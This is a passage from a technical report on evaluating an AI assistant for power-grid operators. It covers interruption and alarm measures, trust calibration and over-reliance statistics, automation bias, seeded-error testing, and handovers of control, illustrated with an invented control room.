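Pan, Yang and colleagues interrupted people diagnosing faults on a nuclear plant simulator in *Influence of Interruptions on the Diagnosis Task Performance*. Complex interruptions led to fewer correct diagnoses and a slower recovery than simple ones. Interruptions that resembled the diagnosis also slowed people down, but did not make them less accurate. This matters for AI assistants because their messages about a current fault will often resemble the work they interrupt. The researchers say the findings still need testing with licensed operators.

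### Taking the measures from logs and video

Logs record alarms, commands and the assistant's messages, but not a colleague's question or a glance at another screen, so the evaluator also needs video. If the crew consents, recording a few shifts and all the simulator sessions is usually enough to show which interruptions the logs miss.

| Measure | How to take it | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
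| Interruptions per hour, by source | Count alarms, calls, colleagues, prompts and the operator's own questions separately | One faulty sensor may repeat the same alarm hundreds of times |
| Delay before attending | Time from the alert to the first look or action that concerns it | The operator may acknowledge an alarm only to silence the horn |
| Resumption lag | Time from the last action in the interruption to the first in the old task | The operator may first check the screen without touching anything |
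| Tasks never resumed | List interrupted tasks that are still open after a time limit set in advance | The operator may have dropped the task for a good reason |
| Steps repeated or skipped | Compare the steps with the procedure | The operator may have repeated a step deliberately, as a check |

In a thesis comparing alarm data from two companies with industry standards, Hills found that frequently repeating alarms corrupted the performance measurements. The evaluator should report the count with and without these alarms.

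Resumption lags also depend on how fast somebody normally works, so Trafton and colleagues subtracted each person's average time between actions. If an operator normally takes three seconds between switching steps, an eight-second lag contains only five seconds of disruption. They also excluded three extremely long lags, which is reasonable in a laboratory, but in a control room these may be the cases in which an operator forgot a task for ten minutes. The evaluator should report the median and look at the longest lags one by one.

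To identify skipped steps, Altmann and colleagues compared each step with the one before it. If an operator carries out steps 1, 2, 4 and 5, step 4 is an error because step 3 is missing, but step 5 is correct because it follows step 4. Without this method, a single slip would make every later step count as wrong.

Deciding what counts as an abandoned task takes more judgement. Zhou and colleagues note that after an interruption, a controller should turn to the most urgent problem, which may not be the old task, so the evaluator should ask the operator about each abandoned task while replaying the video. A second person should also code part of the recordings independently. In the experiment by Trafton and colleagues, a second coder checked 10% of the spoken preparations and agreed with the first in 90% of cases.

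### What the alarm benchmarks were set for

Process plants already have benchmarks for one kind of interruption, alarms. The best known come from EEMUA 191, a guide by an association of equipment users, from the American standard ISA-18.2, and from its international counterpart, IEC 62682. The benchmarks apply to each operator, not to the whole crew.

| Situation | Benchmark | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
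| Normal running | On average, less than 1 alarm in 10 minutes | EEMUA 191 |
| First 10 minutes after a major upset | Fewer than 10 alarms | EEMUA 191 |
| Acceptable day | About 150 alarms, or 1 in 10 minutes | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Most an operator can manage in a day | About 300 alarms, or 2 in 10 minutes | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |
| Alarm flood | Begins above 10 alarms in 10 minutes, ends below 5 | ISA-18.2, IEC 62682 |

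The trade magazine Chemical Engineering explains the reasoning behind the daily figures. An operator has to notice each alarm, investigate it, decide what to do, act, and check that the action worked. One alarm every ten minutes generally leaves enough time for other duties. The benchmarks therefore estimate how many alarms one person can answer properly. They were not set for recommendations from an AI assistant, which may take longer to judge, and they do not measure whether operators resume their previous work.

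The evidence for the exact numbers is thin. Another article in Chemical Engineering says that more human-factors research is needed to validate them. Honeywell's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) cites an earlier average of about five alarms in ten minutes across operating sites, and reports doubts about whether plants can meet the limit for upsets. US safety bodies nevertheless use ISA-18.2 as a benchmark when they investigate events, according to ISA's *From managing to optimizing alarms*. A grid control room can use the numbers as a starting point, but meeting them does not prove that its operators are coping.

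Real alarm floods can far exceed the benchmarks. Human Factors 101's *Alarm management* quotes an account of an incident at Esso in which investigators counted 8,500 alarms in a 12-hour shift. Answering them at 28 seconds each would have taken one operator 66 hours.

An average alarm rate can also hide an alarm flood. A 12-hour shift with 72 alarms averages one every ten minutes, even if 50 of them arrive within one ten-minute period. Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers* therefore includes a separate target that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods should contain more than ten alarms.

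### When fewer alarms mean more interruption

An assistant can remove alarms and still increase the time that operators lose to interruptions. Suppose one operator in the invented control room handles all the alarms and recommendations. Before the assistant is installed, there are 72 alarms a shift. The assistant removes 30 of them but adds its 40 recommendations. Each recommendation interrupts another task for 45 seconds, and the operator does the rest of the two-minute check later, as planned work.

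| | Number per shift | Handling | Resumption lag | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before: alarms | 72 | 20 s | 8 s | 34 min |
| After: alarms | 42 | 20 s | 8 s | 20 min |
| After: recommendations | 40 | 45 s | 8 s | 35 min |
| After: both | 82 | – | – | 55 min |

With the assistant, interruptions take up 63% more of operators' time, even though the alarm rate falls by 42%, from 1.0 to about 0.6 per ten minutes. Judged by the benchmarks, the assistant would count as a success. The reduction of 30 alarms saves only 14 minutes, which offsets the time taken by 15 of the assistant's recommendations.

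A good recommendation may save the operator from working out a solution, so the 55 minutes are not all wasted. The evaluator has to measure that saving separately. Questions that operators ask the assistant would add to the total. The 15 recommendations that arrive during the one-hour disturbance take up 13 minutes of it.

Grouping the recommendations would reduce the number of interruptions more than the total time. If they arrived in ten groups of four, the operator would have 30 fewer interruptions and save four minutes of resumption lag, but the total would still be 51 minutes. Grouping is worthwhile mainly because operators may skip or repeat a step each time they return to an interrupted task. The total time would fall substantially only if the assistant made fewer recommendations or made them quicker to judge.

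### Choosing when to prompt

Designers can make an assistant wait for a pause, rank its messages by urgency, or keep it silent until someone asks. Waiting for a pause imitates what people do. Trafton and colleagues cite studies in which office workers tended to reach a sensible stopping point before they attended to an interruption. *Opportune moments for task interruptions* found that resuming a task added 485 to 639 milliseconds, depending on where in the task the interruption fell. Timing had a real effect, but a difference of 0.15 seconds in a short laboratory task is weak evidence of how much a control room would gain from better timing.

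Pauses are also difficult for software to recognise, because an operator who has stopped clicking may be thinking hard about a fault. During a disturbance, a real pause may not come for half an hour. The Port Arthur assistant forecasts some events 10 minutes or more ahead, so those warnings could wait a minute, but a warning that a line is about to overload could not. Every delayed message therefore needs a deadline after which it appears anyway.

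Aviation research gives some support to ranking by urgency. *Digital Assistant in Aviation* (Causse, Imbert and colleagues, 2025) describes a cockpit assistant that tracks the pilot's gaze and gives spoken reminders such as "check speed". In a test with five pilots, it drew attention to neglected instruments but slightly raised workload in easier scenarios. Its voice could also clash with radio calls. Other researchers later added flight data so that the assistant gave a reminder only when the lapse mattered. This substantially reduced unnecessary alerts, and the assistant still detected inadequate monitoring. The formaldehyde plant experiments also support ranking, since ranked alarms helped more than AI advice during alarm floods.

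An assistant that stays silent until asked lets operators choose when to interrupt their work and make a mental note of their place first. However, operators have to know there is something to ask about. In the formaldehyde experiments, some participants overlooked suggestions already on the screen, and they probably would not have thought to ask for them.

Designs can also combine these approaches. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) developed an assistant for routine tasks with three modes. It can monitor and inform, recommend and wait for confirmation, or start a task and notify the controller, who can veto it. A short cue appears automatically, and the controller can open a fuller explanation. In workshops, expert controllers asked for selective explanations and more time to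 veto. These requests are informed preferences, as the researchers did not measure performance.

In pilot tests by Trafton and colleagues, a countdown to the interruption seemed to hold people's attention and keep them from preparing. A long explanation shown with the alert could do the same, which is a reason to keep the cue short.

None of these studies compares all three designs in a control room. The evaluator could do so in a simulator of the invented room by sending the same messages with each kind of timing, then comparing skipped steps, forgotten tasks and urgent messages that came too late. Until then, a sensible default is to show urgent messages at once in a few words, hold the others for a pause or a deadline, and give explanations on request. Latorella's results suggest using written prompts while an operator is on the phone, with a separate signal if the message can't wait.

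### The alarm that the filter hid

A filter that hides too many alarms will do very well on every measure of interruption, because an alarm that never appears causes no delay, resumption lag or skipped step. In the invented control room, the assistant removes 30 alarms a shift, or 21,900 a year. If only one in 1,000 of these needed a response, the filter would hide about 22 of them a year while saving 14 minutes per shift.

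Checking a sample of hidden alarms is necessary, but it can't rule out that the filter hides important ones. Over 30 days, the filter hides 1,800 alarms. If experts review them all and find none that mattered, and the cases are independent, the true share of important alarms among those hidden could still be as high as 3/1,800, or 0.17%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, the filter would hide about 36 important alarms a year. The evaluator should therefore also hide an important alarm on purpose in the simulator, and measure whether and how quickly the crew finds the fault on the ordinary displays.

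A safer design prevents the assistant's filter from removing or delaying *key alarms*. *Principles for alarm systems design*, a guideline from Norway, defines these as important alarms that remain available and usable even when there are too many alarms to handle. They must include every important safety-related alarm. With this limit, the assistant's errors can't hide key alarms, although the list of key alarms may be incomplete. The evaluator can test this protection by triggering each key alarm during a simulated alarm flood and checking that it appears on time and that the operator notices it.

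## Measuring trust calibration

An operator who has time to think and knows the state of the grid may still follow a wrong recommendation because the assistant is usually right. Another may reject a good one because of a bad experience months ago. Both are failures of *trust calibration*, the match between an operator's trust and the assistant's trustworthiness. Evaluators can ask operators how much they trust the assistant, but to find out whether that trust is justified, they have to compare how operators respond to right and wrong advice.

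### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Much of the research builds on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004). Lee and See argue that workload, self-confidence and the effort of using the software all affect whether trust turns into reliance. In one of their examples of too much reliance, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene after its navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also describe too little reliance, by paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

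Lee and See describe two properties of trust besides calibration. *Resolution* is how precisely trust reflects differences in capability. It is low if an operator trusts a poor system almost as much as an excellent one. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system (functional specificity) and changes when conditions change (temporal specificity).

Suppose the invented assistant is right 98% of the time in five shifts out of six, but only 80% of the time in the sixth, when there is a storm. It averages 95%, so an operator who always expects 95% is well calibrated on average. But the assistant makes eight wrong recommendations in the stormy shift and four in the other five combined, so this operator trusts it too much when most of the errors occur. A single figure for the whole trial doesn't show this, so evaluators have to report results separately for storms and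 quiet periods, and for each of the assistant's functions.

### What trust questionnaires are good for

The trust questionnaire most often used for AI is a 12-item checklist that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. People rate how far they agree with statements such as "The system is reliable" and "The system is deceptive". The score measures their attitude toward the system, so it can miss a change in calibration. If an update doubled the invented assistant's error rate to 10% and every operator gave the same answers as before, the score would stay the same even though calibration had changed.

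People who are generally more ready to trust can even be better at detecting automation failures. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of "complacency" towards automation detected 53% of its failures in one condition, compared with 19% for low scorers. One possible explanation they give is that trusting people are better at adjusting their trust to how the system performs.

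Combining the checklist answers into one score can also hide mixed feelings. Scharowski, Brühlmann and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, had 1,485 people watch and rate interactions with trustworthy and untrustworthy AI. The checklist answers formed two separate scales, one for trust and one for distrust. An operator who relies on the assistant daily but is very wary of it in storms might give it 6 out of 7 on both. Reversing the distrust score and averaging the two gives 4, the same as for an operator who has no strong feelings either way.

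Newer questionnaires divide trust into more components. Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, mention one that separates understanding from performance and another that separates performance from morals. *Development of a Chinese Human-Automation Trust Scale* (2024) settled on 14 items in two groups for trust before use and 11 items in three groups for trust after use. If trust has a different structure once people know a system, a change in the total score between baseline and trial is hard to interpret.

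Hartzler and colleagues also point out that questionnaires are usually given at the end of a session, when trust may already have changed several times. In their experiment, 28 people directed simulated rescue drones while the quality of the suggested routes switched between good and poor every three minutes. Participants could update their trust rating at any time. When their ratings were high, they more often behaved in ways that indicate trust, such as accepting suggestions. This shows that a running rating usefully tracks behaviour, but people's ratings and behaviour can agree even when they misjudge the software.

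Questionnaires are most useful for explaining behaviour that the evaluator has measured in other ways. If two crews reject the same number of good recommendations, one may distrust the software while the other finds the screen too slow, and these problems need different solutions. Managers can also treat a rising distrust score as a sign that a crew may soon stop using the assistant.

### Four outcomes and two error rates

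To measure reliance, the evaluator sorts every recommendation by whether it was right and whether the operator followed it. Suppose a simulator trial in the invented room gives six crews 360 recommendations, of which 60 are seeded errors:

| | Advice right (300) | Advice wrong (60) |
|---|---|---|
| Followed | 285, correct | 24, over-reliance |
| Rejected | 15, under-reliance | 36, correct |

The two error rates have different denominators:

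over-reliance = wrong advice followed ÷ all wrong advice = 24/60 = 40%

under-reliance = right advice rejected ÷ all right advice = 15/300 = 5%

The crews rejected only 60% of the seeded errors, so the assistant fails to meet the 90% minimum that the managers set. With the correlation of 0.2 within crews assumed earlier, the 60 cases are equivalent to about 21 independent cases, so the true rate of over-reliance, estimated here at 40%, could be anywhere from about 19% to 61%.

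An operator who changes a recommendation, for instance by switching the same line ten minutes later, fits neither row of the table. The evaluator should decide before the trial which changes count as following the recommendation. The table also omits scenarios in which the assistant fails to warn the crew, and these need a separate count.

### Sensitivity and bias

A low rate of over-reliance can mean that operators recognise wrong advice, or just that they reject a lot of advice. Signal detection theory separates these two explanations by distinguishing sensitivity from bias. *Sensitivity* is how well operators tell right advice from wrong, and *bias* is their general tendency to follow or reject advice.

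Both use the function z, which converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A share of 50% gives 0, the crews' 95% gives 1.64, and their 40% gives −0.25. With H for the share of right advice followed and F for the share of wrong advice followed:

sensitivity = z(H) − z(F) = 1.64 + 0.25 ≈ 1.9

bias = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (1.64 − 0.25) ≈ −0.7

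A sensitivity of zero would mean the crews followed wrong advice as often as right advice. At 1.9, they can tell right advice from wrong fairly well. The negative bias means they lean towards following advice. With the same sensitivity and no bias, they would follow 83% of right advice and 17% of wrong advice.

If the crews met the limit only by becoming more cautious, they would reject 90% of wrong recommendations but also 27% of right ones, or about ten a shift. To reject 90% of wrong recommendations while still following 95% of right ones, they would need a sensitivity of 2.9. A stern memo can make people more cautious, but raising their sensitivity requires something that helps them recognise an error, such as a display of planned repairs beside the recommendation.

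The evaluator should calculate both numbers for each crew, because the total of 24 could come from three crews that each followed eight wrong recommendations and three that followed none. If a crew followed none, z is infinite. A common remedy is to add half a case to each of the four cells before calculating the shares.

### Why overall accuracy cannot show calibration

Managers will probably ask how often operators make the right decision about a recommendation. In service, where 5% of the advice is wrong, operators who behave as they did in the trial would act correctly in

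0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 60% ≈ 93%

of cases. Someone who accepted everything without reading it would act correctly in 95%. In the trial, the same operators were right 89% of the time and the blind accepter would have been right only 83% of the time. Nobody's behaviour differs between the two calculations. The ranking reverses because the trial contained more wrong advice, so overall accuracy says as much about the assistant as about the people.

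It also counts the two kinds of mistake equally. In an average shift of 40 recommendations, the operators would reject 1.9 right ones and follow 0.8 wrong ones, while the blind accepter would follow both wrong ones. The operators therefore make more mistakes in total but fewer bad switching decisions, and they do better overall if following wrong advice does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. This is nearly always the case in a grid control room, since a crew that rejects a recommendation usually still has the tools it had before.

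Signal detection theory gives the ideal bias for any such ratio of costs, under its usual assumption that the evidence for right and for wrong advice follows two equally wide normal curves:

ideal bias = ln(cost ratio × share wrong ÷ share right) ÷ sensitivity

At an error rate of 5%, the crews' bias of −0.7 would be ideal if following wrong advice were about five times as harmful as rejecting right advice. If it were 19 times as harmful, the ideal bias would be zero. The managers may find it hard to agree on a ratio, but the formula at least gives the ratio that the crews' present behaviour implies.

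### When errors are rare

The calculation for live operation assumed that crews would catch the same share of errors as in the invented trial, which is optimistic. One recommendation in six was wrong in the trial, compared with one in 20 in live operation. Research on searching images has found that people miss more targets when targets are rare, largely because they become more willing to answer that nothing is there.

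If the crews' sensitivity stayed at 1.9 but their bias moved from −0.7 to −1.2, they would follow 98% of right advice and reject only 40% of wrong advice, down from 60%. Their overall accuracy would still rise from 93% to 95%.

Some of this shift is reasonable, because people should question a source less if it is seldom wrong. The ideal bias in the formula also moves towards following recommendations as errors become rarer. The evaluator needs to know whether the shift has gone too far, given how serious an error would be. One way to find out is to run some simulator sessions at an error rate close to the real one, even if each yields only one or two wrong recommendations, and compare the bias with that in sessions where errors are more frequent.

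### Asking for the operator's own judgement first

An operator who follows right advice may have been about to do the same thing anyway. To detect this, researchers ask for a decision before they show the advice, and again afterwards. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out a widely used version of this method by Schemmer and colleagues, who look only at cases where the person and the AI disagree:

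| First judgement | Advice | Keeps own judgement | Changes to the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Correct self-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Incorrect self-reliance | Correct AI reliance |

*Relative self-reliance* is the share of first-row cases in which the person kept their correct judgement. *Relative AI reliance* is the share of second-row cases in which the person adopted the correct advice.

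Suppose the invented trial had recorded operators' first judgements. For 240 of the 300 right recommendations, operators had already chosen the same action. In the other 60 cases they had chosen differently, and they switched to the recommendation in 45, so relative AI reliance is 45/60, or 75%. When the advice was wrong, their first judgement was right in 40 of the 60 cases, and they kept it in 30, so relative self-reliance is 30/40, also 75%. In the other 20 cases, they had made the same mistake as the assistant, and they kept to it 14 times and dropped it six times.

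Of the 24 wrong recommendations that the crews followed, only ten led operators to abandon a correct decision. The other 14 confirmed a mistake the operators had already made. Better training in grid operation might prevent those 14, while training in how to use the assistant would target the ten.

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) describes a simpler measure, the *switch percentage*, which is how often people change their first decision to match the advice. In the invented trial, operators switched in 55 of the 100 cases where only the operator or only the assistant was right at first. The switch percentage doesn't distinguish the 45 changes to a right answer from the ten to a wrong one. The same article reports that people who are confident in their first decision rely on themselves more, particularly when that decision is correct, so confidence is worth recording too.

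Recording a first judgement also lets evaluators test whether the operator and the assistant perform better together than either does alone. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares people's results with a lower standard, which is what the person or the AI would achieve alone, and an upper standard, which is the best anybody could do by combining the information in both predictions. If a crew makes many mistakes but performs only slightly below the upper standard, the assistant needs better information, and warning the crew to be careful would achieve little.

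The extra step changes the work that the evaluator wants to measure. If a first judgement takes a minute, 40 of them add 40 minutes to a shift and use up much of the time that the assistant was supposed to save. Operators who have worked out their own answer are also better prepared to notice a wrong recommendation, and some may defend their answer because they have committed to it. The trial could therefore show less over-reliance than there will be in service, where operators see the recommendation before they have thought about the problem.

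The published evidence also has this weakness. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance. In 20 of them, people decided in several steps, and 20 used novices. For a control room, a sensible compromise is to ask for a first judgement in half of the simulator cases and compare error rates between the two halves. Crews could keep this step permanently for a few decisions that are slow and hard to reverse, but holding back an urgent warning until the operator has typed an answer would be dangerous.

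### Automation bias and explanations

Automation bias, or relying too heavily on a system's output, leads to two kinds of error. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, describes them as errors of *commission*, where people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, and errors of *omission*, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Stein writes about using AI to review nuclear safety documents, but most of the evidence comes from medicine and aviation.

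In medical studies, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after computer advice in 6% to 11% of cases. Trainee doctors reading heart traces were right 57% of the time alone and 48% of the time with a system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Pilots in a simulator shut down an engine because of a false automated alert, although they had said beforehand that they wouldn't. This is a good reason to doubt operators who say they would never follow an obviously wrong recommendation. Colleagues don't necessarily help either. In one experiment, teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

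Explanations may not solve this problem, though designers often hope they will. In the largest medical experiment that Stein describes, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, and systematically biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. With explanations, the biased AI still lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and the 2.2-point difference could easily be due to chance. An explanation can make a wrong answer look well founded, especially to someone with no time to check the reasons.

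Other remedies have mixed results. Raees and Papangelis counted seven studies in which an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five in which it reduced it, and six in which it had no clear effect. Evaluators therefore need to test each new feature, however sensible it seems, with both right and wrong advice, because an explanation that raises H and F equally has only made operators more compliant.

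A stated confidence, such as "80% sure", could help operators decide what to check if it is accurate. Evaluators can test its accuracy during silent running, when about 80% of the recommendations with that label should be right. Suppose the invented assistant marks eight of its 40 recommendations as doubtful, and these include three quarters of the wrong ones. Crews that check only those eight would save 64 minutes a shift but catch at most 75% of the errors, so the assistant would fail the 90% limit.

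### Early failures and training

Operators form trust in a system before they have much experience with it. According to Lee and See, trust can start from reputation and gossip, so one crew's story about a bad recommendation may affect other crews who never saw it. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2015) summarises earlier studies which found that people tend to expect more of automation than of a human adviser at first, and to forgive its mistakes less. An obvious error in the first week could therefore cause crews to reject good advice later, so evaluators should record which errors each crew has already encountered.

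Stein reports that deliberate failures during aviation training reduced automation bias more than warnings that failures were possible, but did not eliminate it. A sense of personal accountability reduced errors of both commission and omission, while following procedures alone did not have the same effect.

Operators' knowledge of the assistant also affects how they use it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* by Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), 60 people played a surveillance game with a software partner. Some first read a six-page description of how it worked, some practised with it, and some did neither. Those who read the description adopted good strategies fastest but took too few risks to get high scores. Those who practised were more willing to experiment but felt they understood the partner less well. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. Most participants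 were keen video gamers, so evaluators shouldn't expect the same results from grid operators. They should at least give every crew in a trial the same preparation.

### Advice that resembles the operator's own method

Air traffic controllers usually have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart, so they may reject a good solution because it isn't theirs. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, tested this with 16 professional controllers. Some of the automated advice replayed each controller's own earlier solution in a form the controller would not recognise. Controllers accepted this advice more often than advice in a different style, agreed with it more and responded faster. The researchers call the similarity between the advice and the controller's own solution *strategic conformance*.

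However, the controllers rejected their own solutions 25% of the time when they believed a machine had produced them. This looks like prejudice against automation, so in the 2015 follow-up Westin and colleagues gave five experienced controllers the same kinds of advice and said it came from either a colleague or software. The controllers accepted 19 of 20 recommendations regardless of the stated source, but in a questionnaire they rated the "human" solutions as safer and more like their own.

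Inconsistency may explain more of the rejections. Four of the 14 controllers in the follow-up did not solve the same conflict consistently across all four attempts under any of the researchers' definitions. A controller who rejects the solution they chose last month may just have chosen a different one today. Evaluators should therefore count a rejection as under-reliance only when it leads to a worse decision, not when the controller replaces one safe solution with another.

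The near-total acceptance by experienced controllers is also weak evidence that their trust was well calibrated. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. The researchers had told everyone that the advice would always solve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way, so accepting all of it was a safe strategy. The experiment included no wrong advice, so it can't show whether these controllers would have noticed any. The nine trainees in the follow-up accepted recommendations in their own style only slightly more often than those in a colleague's (14 of 18 versus 12 of 18).

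A larger experiment used machine learning to produce the advice. Westin, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The advice was based on the controller's own preferences, those of the group, or a calculated optimum. It came with one of three levels of detail: a line showing the new heading, the line plus a diagram of the conflict, or both plus a written explanation.

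Similarity affected the controllers' responses, but not consistently. In one Italian scenario they preferred optimal advice to advice based on their own habits, while in one Swedish scenario they preferred advice based on their own or the group's habits. One reason may be that each personal model was based on only six earlier solutions. The article's conclusion that personalisation makes advice more acceptable goes somewhat beyond these results.

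More detailed explanations did not make controllers accept more advice, and sometimes they accepted less. The added detail showed the software's target distance between aircraft. Controllers who preferred a similar distance tended to respond as well as before or better, while those who preferred a different one tended to change the advice. The researchers argue that transparency should work this way, since better understanding should make people reject unsuitable advice. If so, an evaluator who judges an explanation by the acceptance rate may discard a good one.

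An assistant that imitates an operator's method will probably also imitate the operator's mistakes, which are the errors the operator is least likely to notice. These experiments did not test this risk of conformance. The seeded errors in the invented room should therefore include some that resemble the crew's usual way of working and some that do not. If crews catch mainly the unfamiliar errors, they are judging the advice by its style.

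### Planting errors in live operation

Simulator trials can't show how carefully a crew checks advice on an ordinary shift, but planting errors in the live system might. Airports already do something similar with *threat image projection*, in which software adds a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's real bag. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without the added image. The idea is older than airport screening. *One year later*, by Schwaninger and Wales, traces its basic principles to a 1964 discussion of radar monitoring and industrial inspection.

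*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million projected threat images shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. About 3% of bags carried a projected image. Roughly 100 images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. This is enough to compare groups, but decisions about individuals require at least 0.8, which took about 160 to 320 images per screener, depending on the period.

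The scores also predicted how well screeners did in 1,184 covert tests, in which testers tried to smuggle real prohibited items through security. Screeners who were one standard deviation better at spotting projected threats had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item. But screeners found a larger share of projected threats than of real ones, so a score of 90% doesn't mean a screener would find 90% of real bombs. The system had no usable record of false alarms, which made it impossible to calculate sensitivity and bias. A control room would have the same problem if it recorded only how many planted errors crews caught.

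Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, found that about one in six projected images looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Poor alignment made a threat easier to detect, but it affected the overall miss rate by only about one percentage point. Unusual wording or timing could similarly reveal that a recommendation was planted, so it is better to reuse genuine errors from silent running.

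Bye suggests that language models' tendency to invent things might be used to keep operators active and alert, by giving them good and bad advice in random order. Bye calls this "a wild idea" and admits that it may be too wild.

The safety objection is that operators can't undo the effects of switching a power line, whereas airport screeners can hold a bag for a second look. Suppose the hypothetical control room planted 100 errors per crew every six months, using the airport figure as a rough guide. This would add 1.6 wrong recommendations per shift on average and raise the error rate from 5% to almost 9%. If crews behaved as in the trial, they would follow 480 of the 1,200 planted errors each year. Software would have to block all 480 commands before they reached the grid, and a fault in that software could cause the kind of blackout the test was meant to prevent.

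Even if the block never failed, the crew would spend time on false problems while real ones developed. Operators might also dismiss a genuine warning as another test. Planted errors make the assistant less trustworthy during the test than it normally is, so a crew that adjusted its trust perfectly to them would trust the assistant too little afterward.

The second objection concerns consent. The screeners in the airport study knew the system was monitoring them. Under EU rules, screeners who score too low must have extra training, and some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results. Control-room crews should likewise know that planted errors exist, who sees the scores and what the consequences may be, even if they don't know when an error will come. Secret tests might produce more natural behaviour for a while, but once operators found out, they would have good reason to distrust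 both the assistant and their managers.

These objections are decisive for advice that affects the live system, as long as safer methods can answer most of the same questions. The control room can seed errors across ordinary simulator training days. It can also show an operator who is off the desk a recorded situation with a recommendation, clearly marked as an exercise and on a screen that can't send commands. Both methods lose some realism because people know they are in an exercise, but neither gives a wrong instruction to someone who could carry it out on the live system.

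The third method uses the assistant's own errors instead of planted ones. In the invented room, a random sample of 400 live recommendations would contain about 20 wrong ones. Experts can identify them afterwards, using the complete data, and then check the log to see whether the crew followed them. They should judge the advice before they see what the crew did, so that a good outcome doesn't make bad advice look better. The sample has to be random because a review of only rejected advice would miss every error that the crew followed.

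## Testing transfers of control between assistant and operator

When an assistant carries out part of the work itself, the operator sometimes has to take over that task, perhaps in a hurry and without having followed it closely. This doesn't happen when the assistant only makes recommendations, because the operator stays in control throughout. Evaluators have to test transfers of control in a simulator, because the hardest ones are rare in live operation and too dangerous to stage there.

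So far, the invented assistant has only given advice. Suppose the managers also let it switch capacitor banks, which support the voltage, in the northern half of the grid. Operators can take over this task at any time and give it back later.

### Five transfers and their tests

| Transfer | Test in the invented room | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The operator takes over by choice | The assistant lets the voltage sink although a spare bank is available. In a matching scenario, it makes an odd-looking choice that is right | Whether the operator steps in before the limit, and leaves the assistant alone in the matching scenario |
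| The assistant calls for help | It reports that it will be unable to hold the voltage, 30 minutes ahead in one scenario and five in another | Whether the crew has a workable plan in time |
| The assistant fails openly | A message reports that it has stopped | Whether the crew finds out which commands it had already sent |
| The assistant fails silently | It stops switching, but its screen looks normal | Who notices, when, and from what clue |
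| The operator hands the task back | The operator has opened a line by hand in the meantime | Whether the assistant's next commands allow for the open line |

The same measures apply to all five transfers. *Warning time* runs from the first alert or visible sign to when the grid would leave its limits without intervention. *Time to first correct action* runs from the call or failure, even if nobody noticed it. When a task goes back to the assistant, the software must take the first correct action. The *quality of the first minutes* covers how long the voltage stays outside its limits, how many commands the crew has to reverse, and which other tasks the crew drops.

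The last measure is whether everyone knew who was in charge. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* treats this as a condition for keeping operators accountable. The evaluator can pause the simulator, as in SAGAT, ask each operator separately who controls the northern voltage, and compare the answers with the log. This may show that two people both believe they have the task, or that each believes the other has it. If three operators each have an independent 90% chance of answering correctly, all three will be right only 73% of the time.

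### Why reaction time alone is a poor score

Suppose the invented assistant fails openly in front of two crews:

| | Crew A | Crew B |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "take over" | 4 s | 25 s |
| First correct action | 210 s | 70 s |
| Commands reversed later | 3 | 0 |
| Voltage outside its limits | 6 min | 2 min |
| Operators who know who is in charge | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Crew A reacts six times as fast as Crew B but does worse on every other measure. Crew B spends its first 25 seconds checking the voltage and the assistant's last commands, and an evaluator who measured only reaction time would count that against it.

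Fast action can also make matters worse, so a test that measures only reaction time might rate a harmful response highly. NRC's *Managing the Effects of Degraded Digital Instrumentation and Control Conditions* (2025) describes a chemical plant where an overloaded control computer stopped updating the screens. Operators waiting for a response moved valves fully open or closed, and the upset grew until the unit had to shut down.

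After a silent failure, only a reaction time measured from the failure itself reflects the danger to the grid. If a crew takes an hour to notice the failure and then acts within ten seconds, its reaction time is an hour and ten seconds measured from the failure, but ten seconds measured from when the crew noticed.

### Voluntary and forced transfers in a US Army study

Designers can let either the operator or the software decide on each transfer of control. In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches at the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory with 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. Each aviator did four tasks at once on a desktop computer: watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target, and balancing fuel tanks.

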